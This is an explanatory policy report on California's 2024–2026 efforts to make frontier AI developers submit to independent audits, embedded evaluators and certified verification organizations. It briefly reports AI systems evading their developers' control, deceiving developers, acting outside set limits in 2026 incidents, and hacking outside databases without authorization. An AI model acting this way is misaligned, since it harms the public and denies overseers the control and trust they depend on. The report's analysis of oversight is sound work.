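# Independent Oversight and Embedded Auditors at Frontier AI Developers: California's 2026 Proposals

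## What California proposed, and the terms it uses

On 18 November 2026 the State of California published recommendations for regulating the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). The California Government Operations Agency (GovOps), a cabinet-level agency that includes the state's Department of Technology, wrote them and consulted the state's emergency office and four outside experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had convened that autumn. On oversight, GovOps mainly advised that the state set safety standards for AI developers and that independent auditors continually check the companies against them. So far the companies have written most of their own safety rules, tested their own models and decided how much of the results to disclose. California's response matters well outside the state because so much of the industry is there. In the State of California's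 *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom counted 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies as Californian.

Under the proposal, the state would write baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent bodies would test and verify their models at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would license the auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical skill. GovOps also advised the state to consider having officials assign evaluations to the auditors instead of letting AI companies hire their own, Khari Johnson reported in Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The wider package includes powers to order the emergency shutdown of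 a dangerous model and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The recommendations are not law and will bind no company unless the Legislature passes a bill and the governor signs it. Signing would fall to Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of reactions, Becerra called the recommendations "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly with the Legislature. In the same collection, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the report but noted that GovOps had left the Legislature to decide who pays the auditors and who selects them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has already followed with a bill, the *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), introduced on 7 December.

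### Which models and companies the law covers

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, currently governs the companies. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in 2026. It is mainly a disclosure law, and most of the terms in the current debate come from its definitions.

The broadest of these terms is "foundation model", which means a model that is trained on a broad set of data, produces general output, and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. If 50,000 chips each performed a million billion operations a second without pause, they would need a little over three weeks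 to reach that number. The count includes the original training run and any later changes the developer makes to the model, such as fine-tuning on narrower data or reinforcement learning (practice by trial and reward).

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has begun to. A *large* frontier developer must also have had, together with its affiliates, gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The strictest duties fall only on companies that meet both tests. A start-up that trains a frontier model but has little revenue has the lighter duties of an ordinary frontier developer, and the law does not cover a company that trains only small models, however high its revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that in practice the law applies to about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and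 Microsoft.

Both tests have weaknesses. Revenue is a poor measure of the size of a laboratory funded by investors, so GovOps would let heavy spending on AI research qualify a company as large regardless of revenue (the ASSURE Act sets the threshold at $100 million a year). The computing test has become outdated faster. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

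A company remains a frontier developer under SB 53 even if its newest model falls below the computation threshold, as long as one earlier model exceeded it. But some of its duties depend on the model. It must report critical safety incidents that involve its frontier models, while the California Legislature only encouraged it to report those that involve its other models. One of the most capable models in the world could therefore fall below the threshold and cause a serious incident that its developer had no duty under SB 53 to report. Usually, only the developer knows how much computation a model required. According to Kaplan, public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. Legislators seem to have foreseen some of these problems. They instructed the Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions, and to consider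 whether anyone other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

### Evaluation, audit and verification

These checks are meant to address catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

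An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. If a company is worried about the biological case, testers might give its model a set of laboratory-planning problems and compare its answers with those of trained virologists. The result may be an excellent measurement, but it does not show what the company did with it.

An audit is an independent check of the company's claims and practices against a stated standard. Suppose the company has publicly promised to run the virology test before every release and to hold back any model that scores above a certain mark. An auditor would review the test records and release decisions, question the staff, perhaps repeat the test, and report whether the company kept its promise. The result depends on the standard, because a company that set the mark too high could pass the audit with a dangerous model.

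Senate Bill 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, gives "verification" a more specific meaning than the ordinary one of confirming that a claim is true. It defines an independent verification organization, or IVO, as a body that GovOps has designated for its demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in identifying the measures and methods for doing so. A separate law covers ordinary AI auditors and provides for an enrollment process at GovOps and minimum standards for their work. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) outlines an early version of that law. Staff of a California Assembly committee, writing about an earlier draft of SB 813, explained that an auditor checks whether a system meets the legal minimum, while an IVO is "effectively" a super-auditor that can assess whether the system goes beyond it. In the virology example, an IVO could ask whether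 the safeguards would stop a determined user from getting help with a weapon, regardless of what the company had promised.

Few people keep to these distinctions outside statutes. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) described "AI evaluators" as people who audit systems on behalf of the companies that make them, which combines two of the terms. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) referred to "independent lab monitors". OpenAI prefers "assessor", and the ASSURE Act uses "evaluator". A title is therefore weak evidence of what its holder may see or whom they may tell, and those powers differ considerably between arrangements.

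They also depend on how long the auditor stays. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have required developers to retain an outside auditor once a year to check their compliance and write a report. That would have been a periodic audit, in which the auditor examines a period that has mostly passed and then leaves. Between visits, a developer can train a model, use it inside the company and release it.

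An embedded auditor works inside the company on a continuing basis. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announced a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access to processes, systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. The evaluators are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as the share of AI research that AI itself performs. An embedded auditor can notice when a safeguard fails, or when staff are already relying on a model whose risk assessment is unfinished. An auditor who visits once a year would have to reconstruct such events from records, which might not exist. However, being embedded does not by itself make an auditor independent. An auditor whom the company invited and can ask to leave may hesitate to report what they see.

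### Self-policing as a chain of steps

GovOps wants to replace self-policing, in which a company writes its own rules, runs the tests, judges the results and decides what to publish. SB 53 made parts of this process compulsory and some of it public, but left the company in charge of every step.

The first step is writing the rule. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The company itself defines the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous and chooses the safeguards to apply beyond them. In 2025, staff of a California Assembly committee said the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". An outsider could take part at this step by setting the standard, and GovOps would give that job to the state.

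The company's own staff may then run the test, or the company may invite an outside evaluator on terms it has agreed to. With each new frontier model, a large developer must disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, but under the current text it could apparently comply by reporting that none did. An outsider with a right of entry could choose the tests and run them on the version of the model that the company's engineers use, which may be much more advanced than the one on sale.

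Judging the result leaves the most room for discretion. If the model solves 60 percent of the virology problems, and the framework sets the threshold at "significant help to a novice", somebody must decide whether the model has crossed it and whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. At present, that decision is made by an employee of the company, which faces pressure from competitors and a release date. An outside auditor could judge the same evidence independently and put any disagreement in writing. Overruling the company would take a public authority with a power such as the emergency shutdown order that GovOps recommended.

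The last step is deciding what to publish. The developer releases summaries of its risk assessments, and it may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years, but SB 53 provides no routine way for anyone outside the company to read that text. An auditor could read the unredacted version at this point, or report directly to the state. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan noted when she introduced her bill that much of what the public knows about the loss-of-control incidents of 2026, in which AI systems acted outside the limits their developers or users had set, came from companies that chose to report them.

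There is a serious case for this design. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, describes SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma. A government that regulates a fast-moving technology too early may entrench bad policy, but one that waits may leave the public exposed. The state therefore trusts the companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. SB 53 provides less for verification than for trust, because it neither requires audits nor provides for state officials to test models. Legal protection for employees who report dangers gives the state one way to learn about the earlier steps, but only if an employee becomes alarmed enough to report. Otherwise the state mostly relies on what the company has written down.

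### The three state bodies

Besides writing the November recommendations, GovOps carries out the two 2026 laws on AI auditors and verification organizations. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) receives developers' reports of critical safety incidents and their confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Roughly, a critical safety incident occurs when someone is hurt because a frontier model escapes control or an intruder gets access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), when a catastrophic risk comes about, or when the model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk.

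Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under SB 53. The penalties run up to $1 million per violation, about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. A developer can be penalized for failing to follow its own framework, but not for writing an undemanding one, as long as it covers the topics the statute lists.

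## 2024 and 2025: audits proposed and dropped, company disclosure made law

California twice came close to requiring independent audits of frontier developers before GovOps recommended them in 2026. Both times, the requirement was in a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024. Legislators removed the audit clause from the second, SB 53, about a week before they passed it.

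### The annual audit in SB 1047

SB 1047 would have applied mainly to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol, the forerunner of today's frontier AI framework. Before using or releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

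The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have required a yearly outside audit from 1 January 2026. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had met its legal duties as well as followed its own protocol. One of those duties was to take reasonable care to avoid producing a dangerous model, so an auditor could have found that a company had fully followed its protocol but still broken the law because the protocol was too weak.

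The bill also contained rules to make an audit feasible. It required a developer to state its protocol's requirements objectively and specifically enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had met them, and to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material where necessary. The signed report would have covered the company's compliance, any breaches and its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority.

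The developer would have kept the full report, published a redacted version and sent that version to the Attorney General, who could have requested the full text. The public could not have obtained the Attorney General's copy under the state's public records law. The developer would have hired its own auditor, and the bill left GovOps to write binding rules on auditors' independence. Those rules were not due until January 2027, so the first year's auditors could have worked without them. An auditor who broke the law intentionally or recklessly could have faced penalties of up to $10 million for a set of related violations.

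### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In the passages of his veto message reproduced in Bennett (2025), *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*, Newsom objected mainly to the bill's choice of models, and his stated reasons had little to do with audits. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models turned out to be equally dangerous or worse. He also complained that the bill set strict standards for large systems even when they performed basic functions, and ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading, and pointed to guidance that the federal government's AI Safety Institute was then preparing. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a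 catastrophe and that safety protocols were necessary.

The objection about size has held up fairly well, as the Claude models of 2026 show. But it applies equally to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later with the same computing threshold and an added revenue threshold.

### The working group and "trust but verify"

Newsom then asked three scholars to help the state develop a better approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. It took no position on any bill but offered principles based on "trust but verify", with independent checks on the industry's safety claims.

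In the passages that Bennett quoted, the writers argued that the state should make developers publish what they know about their own models, because developers have the most complete information. They cited the tobacco industry as an example of what can happen when companies keep such research to themselves. But a company can disclose only what it has found out, and the writers judged that developers alone could not fully understand the risks of a technology that was changing and spreading so quickly. They thought outsiders could fill the gaps, because there are far more of them than any company could employ, they have a wider range of backgrounds, and they have no business relationship with the developer to protect. The writers added that if outsiders verified what companies disclosed, the companies might compete on safety, because everyone would notice which of them had cut corners.

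This reasoning supports independent testing better than it supports the audit clauses that California legislators wrote. The working group distinguished third parties from "second-party contractors", whom the developer hires. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has the kind of contractual tie that the group wanted evaluators to avoid. Bommasani and colleagues also favoured safe harbors, or legal protection for third-party evaluators, which would help researchers who have no contract with the company.

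People who commented on the group's March 2025 draft objected that the evaluation field was immature and lacked agreed standards, and that evaluators struggled to get access to the models they were supposed to assess. Legislators soon had to decide whether to do without audits because of these problems or give auditors more time.

### How SB 53 gained an audit clause and lost it

SB 53 had no audit clause when it reached the Assembly's privacy committee in July 2025. New York's legislature had recently passed the RAISE Act, a similar bill that included one. Bennett, who prepared the committee's analysis, called this arguably the most significant difference between the two bills. He wrote that transparency without independent oversight was like letting students grade their own exams. Wiener agreed to add annual audits, and the committee approved the bill on 16 July over renewed objections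 from technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

The new clause was weaker than the one in SB 1047. An auditor, rather than the company itself, would have determined whether the company had substantially complied with its own protocol over the past year, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to tell. The second question was a clever addition, because a company could otherwise avoid violations by keeping its protocol vague. But the company would still have written the protocol, and the auditor would not have judged whether it was any good.

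The auditor would have had access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, and would have needed at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the technical safety of AI models. The company would have had to keep the report for five years but not publish it. The auditor would have sent the Attorney General a "high-level summary" within 30 days. The Attorney General could have shared the summary with the governor, legislators or federal officials, and would have included it in an anonymized annual report. An auditor who broke the rules would have faced a penalty of up to $10,000.

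None of this would have started until 2030. Critics of several AI bills had warned that there were too few qualified auditors, and the delay would have given the profession about four years to grow. Bennett argued that government should encourage a market that serves the public when economic forces do not. He also wrote that audits should not have to wait for a catastrophe. However, 2030 was a long way off for an industry whose models can be out of date within months.

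The audit clause lasted about seven weeks. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that in late August Wiener was negotiating with the bill's opponents in the technology industry while trying to persuade Newsom to sign it. The San Francisco Public Press described two rounds of amendments that weakened the bill, one when it left the Assembly's appropriations committee on 29 August and a larger one by 5 September. The second round most probably removed the audit clause. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025) attributed the removal to "recent amendments", which it noted had gone into print late the week before.

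The same staff said the reason was "to address opposition concerns", but did not say whose. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said in an interview on 17 September that he could not recall many of the details. The change was therefore a concession to opponents, but the public evidence does not show who demanded it, or whether Newsom's office made it a condition of his signature. The shortage of auditors does not convincingly explain the change, because the 2030 start date had already dealt with that problem.

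The Assembly then passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September, the Senate agreed to the changes by 29 to 8 the next day, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The committee's staff acknowledged that some advocacy groups may not have had time to update their positions on the bill before the last committee hearing.

Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, wrote to the committee that the bill put "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure, and contrasted this with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, however, concluded that without audits, enforcement had become more "trust" than "verify". That is closer to the view of the working group, which had called transparency valuable but insufficient without outside assessment.

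### What SB 53 requires, and who checks

**The framework.** A large frontier developer's framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of third parties, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models internally. The company must review the document at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Anyone can check that the document exists and covers the ten topics, but nobody has the job of checking that the company follows it. The advocacy group ARI concluded in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also quoted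 Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers must report basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include their risk summaries and state how far outside evaluators took part. Independent researchers can check some of this by testing the released model and comparing their results with the company's, but they cannot see the company's own tests or any more capable version it kept for internal use.

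The July version of the bill would have required the company to disclose much more about any outside evaluation: how much access it had given the evaluator before release, whether the evaluator was independent, and what limits it had placed on the evaluator's freedom to speak to the public or to officials. Without those details, a reader cannot tell whether an evaluation was thorough or was brief and done on the company's terms.

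**Incident reports.** A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. OES must review every report from a developer and may review reports from the public. From 2027, it must send legislators and the governor an annual summary that omits company names. Legislators will see a particular company's report only if OES or the Attorney General decides to share it.

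The September amendments also narrowed the incidents that companies must report. In July the bill had covered any theft of model weights and any loss of control that damaged property. The final version requires companies to report theft only if someone is physically harmed, as the San Francisco Public Press noted, and sets a similar condition for loss of control. Such limits had an effect within a year. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the first hacks by rogue AI systems in 2026, and Wiener called that a mistake.

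A company may use a model internally long before it sells it, and the committee's staff warned that the most serious risks could emerge in that period. Large developers must send OES summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use every three months, unless they tell OES in writing that they will follow another reasonable schedule. The July version of the bill would have made companies publish the assessments themselves. Under the enacted law, only OES staff with a specific need to know may read even the summaries. Trade groups still worried, reasonably, that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain them. But the restriction leaves a few officials as the only outsiders who read a company's account of its most advanced models. The company carries out the assessment and writes the summary, and the officials have little to compare it with.

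Employees are best placed to notice a false statement in any of these documents. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken this law. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

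The September amendments removed contractors from this protection, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that this would leave auditors and red-teamers (outside testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses) unprotected. The July version would have prohibited developers from using contracts to stop outside firms that worked on catastrophic risk, or those firms' employees, from taking serious concerns to the authorities. An outside evaluator who finds something alarming now has less protection under SB 53 than a member of the company's safety team would. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymized annual summary of employees' reports, but the law sets up no body to investigate them.

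**Penalties.** The maximum penalty also fell. The July version allowed up to $10 million when a company knowingly created a risk of death or catastrophe for a second time, while the final law allows up to $1 million per violation. For the most serious violations, SB 1047 would have allowed up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. The trade groups thought $1 million was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. In a lawsuit, a judge could compare the company's statements with its internal records, but the Attorney General would first need grounds to sue.

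Private lawsuits could provide another check. Transformer pointed out that published safety policies create a public record, which judges and juries could use to decide what counts as reasonable care. A company that ignores its own framework might have to pay far more than the statutory penalty. However, a lawsuit would usually reveal a faulty risk assessment only after someone had been harmed.

### The law's first year, according to the Carnegie study

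The most substantial review of this design is *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment study of November 2026. It observed that risks that were hypothetical when Newsom signed SB 53 had since been documented. AI models had found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and had gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Ziosi and her co-authors expected such incidents to become more frequent and more serious. They also noted that SB 53 had inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

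They regard the law as a critical first step and defend its basic logic. SB 53 was meant to produce evidence about AI risks to improve later policies, and by that standard even an uneventful year of disclosures would have been useful. But they conclude that California also needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. Some of the decisions are about implementation, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

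The study gives SB 53 more credit for verification than the law's text justifies. It describes the approach as one that "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims", although the law requires no audits. By recommending a stronger system of evaluators, the study in effect admits that the verification part of the approach is unfinished. Its summary does not specify whether the law should require developers to admit those evaluators, the question legislators had dropped in September 2025.

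Several of the writers have a stake in the answer. Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 working group and helped give California the idea of "trust but verify," is also a co-author of this study. He worked on the study at Carnegie, but the author list now gives his affiliation as Anthropic, one of the companies the state is supposed to verify. He is reportedly its chief global affairs officer. Dean Ball, a member of the study's advisory group, has moved to OpenAI. Another co-author, Michael Chen, has joined OES, the office that receives the companies' reports.

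## January to September 2026: laws for certifying and registering auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors rather than AI companies. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, directs GovOps to recognize independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence.

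In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), staff listed bills on companion chatbots and health-care AI that, like SB 53, had required audits in earlier versions but lost the requirement. As of July 2026, California had enacted no such requirement. For an explanation, the staff turned to a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups, which called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and resources. The staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards. That was a generous reading, since the trade groups had made the complaint while opposing AB 1405, which was meant to provide part of that framework.

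### The idea of regulatory markets

SB 813 grew out of a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They first set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which starts from two problems. Legislators and officials cannot write detailed technical rules as fast as AI changes. But if they leave the details to industry standards bodies, private engineers whom voters cannot hold to account decide questions of value, such as what counts as discrimination by a hiring system. The public may not even be able to read the standards. Hadfield and Clark had to pay about $2,500 for 14 AI standards from the International Organization for Standardization and agree not to share them.

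Hadfield and Clark propose dividing the work between government and private regulators. The government sets the required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that can demonstrate that their methods achieve it. Every company in the industry must hire one of these regulators, but may choose which and may later switch. The regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors its clients and can fine them. Hadfield and Clark expect the prospect of profit to attract investors and engineers to AI testing, and they doubt that government agencies would ever develop the necessary technology themselves.

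The proposal's example is red-teaming for biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A panel of experts would license companies whose tests justified high confidence that a model could not be manipulated into helping terrorists make a toxin. The panel would decide what "high confidence" meant, re-examine the licensed companies often, and replace this general standard with more specific requirements as it learned more. AI companies already do this kind of testing, but their own managers decide what counts as a good result.

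The main weakness is that a company free to choose its regulator has a reason to choose a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark answer that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because a regulator whose clients missed the government's target would lose its licence. This works if the government can measure the outcome, as it can with car accidents, which are common enough for officials to compare one regulator's clients with another's. Catastrophes caused by AI are too rare for that comparison, so a strict regulator and a careless one could both have perfect records until the first disaster. For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark rely on the panel's judgment instead of a number, so the system would depend on whether the panel's members could tell a thorough test from a superficial one.

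They also acknowledge that a regulatory market needs enough business to support several competing regulators. SB 53 probably applies to only a handful of companies, so a private regulator that displeased one client might lose much of its income.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, used game theory to study how regulators would behave in such a market. In their model, a thorough regulator spends more than a superficial one, and each AI company sees how thorough its regulator is before deciding how careful to be. Without the right government incentives, regulators choose to be superficial. A flat subsidy does not help if officials cannot tell thorough regulators from superficial ones. Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch also falls short, because companies that face a thorough regulator start to behave safely, so the regulator catches nobody and earns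 nothing.

Bova and his co-authors therefore recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. Their model is very simple (its superficial regulators never detect anything), but it shows a practical difficulty for a licensing law. Someone in government must be able to discover what the private regulator missed, which takes much of the expertise the government hoped to get from the market.

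### Legal protection for certified developers

In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the law requires companies to submit to private regulators. McNerney's original bill, introduced in 2025, instead offered them legal protection for doing so. The Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications as safe. If a certified product later injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence in court, except against a claim of intentional misconduct.

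The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "near total immunity" and gave an example. A company installs certified driving software in its fleet, notices serious safety problems, and sends the cars out anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. The family could not have recovered damages from the company or the software's developer, even if both had been negligent, though the certifier might have lost its designation. Companies that used certified products would also have had a reason not to investigate them, because evidence that they knew of a danger might have made the harm look intentional.

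The staff also warned of a "race to the bottom" among certifiers competing for clients. Immunity would have made this problem worse, because a certificate that cancels liability is valuable even if the tests behind it are poor. The bill's safeguards against lenient certifiers were weak. The Attorney General could not have changed a certifier's plan, and each certifier would have audited its own independence from the industry. The bill's sponsor, an organization called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself and thought only a handful of organizations would qualify.

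Supporters saw the scheme as a way to regulate a fast-changing technology without writing the technical details into law. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised it as a voluntary alternative to heavy-handed regulation, but cautioned legislators about who would certify that companies were acting in good faith. The scheme offered companies legal protection to persuade them to volunteer.

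Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, answered that companies did not need it because a judge or jury can already consider that a defendant followed a good safety standard. If the standard was bad, the group argued, injured people should still be able to sue. A coalition of technology and children's groups added that if legislators wanted AI companies to accept regulation, they could simply require it. Trade groups also opposed the bill, for different reasons. The Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were undefined and that the bill excluded industry from the certifying bodies.

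The critics had the better argument, because liability gives a company a reason to keep looking for dangers after release, when people use a model in ways that no certifier tested. McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption, which the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the following month. A court would have presumed that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff produced evidence otherwise. Companies that merely used the product would have lost their protection.

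The bill stayed in that committee until January 2026, and by then McNerney had removed the presumption as well. In the version described in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), a new state commission would choose the certifiers, now called IVOs. TechNet, a trade group that had opposed the bill from the start, now objected that it lacked "clear incentives". The objection was reasonable, since companies no longer had any obvious reason to seek certification.

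By June, the bill proposed a seven-member commission that would write two sets of standards for AI systems, a minimum based on state law and an advanced standard for companies that wanted to show they did better. The Chamber of Commerce argued that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators then dropped the commission and gave GovOps a reduced set of duties. On 30 August the Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and the Senate agreed to the final version 37 to 0.

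These changes removed most of the regulatory market that Hadfield and Clark wanted, in which the government would set outcomes, license private regulators and make companies hire them. SB 813 now provides for something like the licence, but it doesn't set outcomes or require companies to hire the regulators.

### How SB 813 recognizes verification organizations

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows individuals, partnerships, universities, nonprofits and corporations to apply. An applicant must show that it is qualified and disclose the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it plans to use. GovOps must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system or model in operation, has enough technical experts, and can stay independent of the companies it assesses. The law covers AI in general, so an IVO might specialize in medical software and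 never examine a frontier model.

An IVO may not depend on the assessed company for its operations or management, and the company may not control its conclusions. The IVO may accept payment from the company at reasonable market rates, provided that neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. That rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an IVO could still worry that it would lose the next contract after an unfavourable one, a risk that depends on who chooses and pays the auditor.

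GovOps must also write procedures for suspending or ending recognition. The grounds it must consider are failure to follow appropriate standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, weak cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. The 2025 bill also let the Attorney General revoke a designation when a certified product caused significant harm. The final list omits this ground, which was the closest the bill came to Hadfield and Clark's idea of judging private regulators by outcomes.

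Each IVO must report to GovOps and the Legislature once a year, beginning no earlier than 12 months after its recognition. The report must summarize the IVO's standards and methods and disclose relevant changes in its governance or funding. The law does not require the report to include what the IVO found at any company, so legislators could learn how an IVO tests for dangerous capabilities without learning that a particular model had them.

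A clause that the privacy committee added in July 2026 keeps a small part of the old legal protection. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, the fact that someone audited the system according to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A developer could cite the audit as evidence of care, but a jury could still find the developer negligent. This is close to what the plaintiffs' lawyers had said courts could do without a new law.

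SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. GovOps has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria and procedures, but Newsom ordered it to work faster than the new laws require. McNerney said SB 813 carries out a main recommendation of the governor's expert group. However, the law lets a developer hire its own IVO, and the group would not have counted an IVO hired this way as a third party.

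### How AB 1405 registers auditors

Bauer-Kahan's law covers a narrower kind of work, the "covered AI audit", which examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer had followed its frontier AI framework would probably qualify. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering with GovOps.

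Under AB 1405, any individual, partnership or corporation that assesses AI for others can register. It must pay an annual fee, list its certifications and the laws under which it conducts audits, and describe its services in at most 500 words. It must also submit its operating procedure, name the standards it applies, and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. GovOps will publish this information but does not have to test whether the auditor is competent. A registered auditor has a continuing duty to assign people who collectively have the necessary skills, and can lose its registration if it does not.

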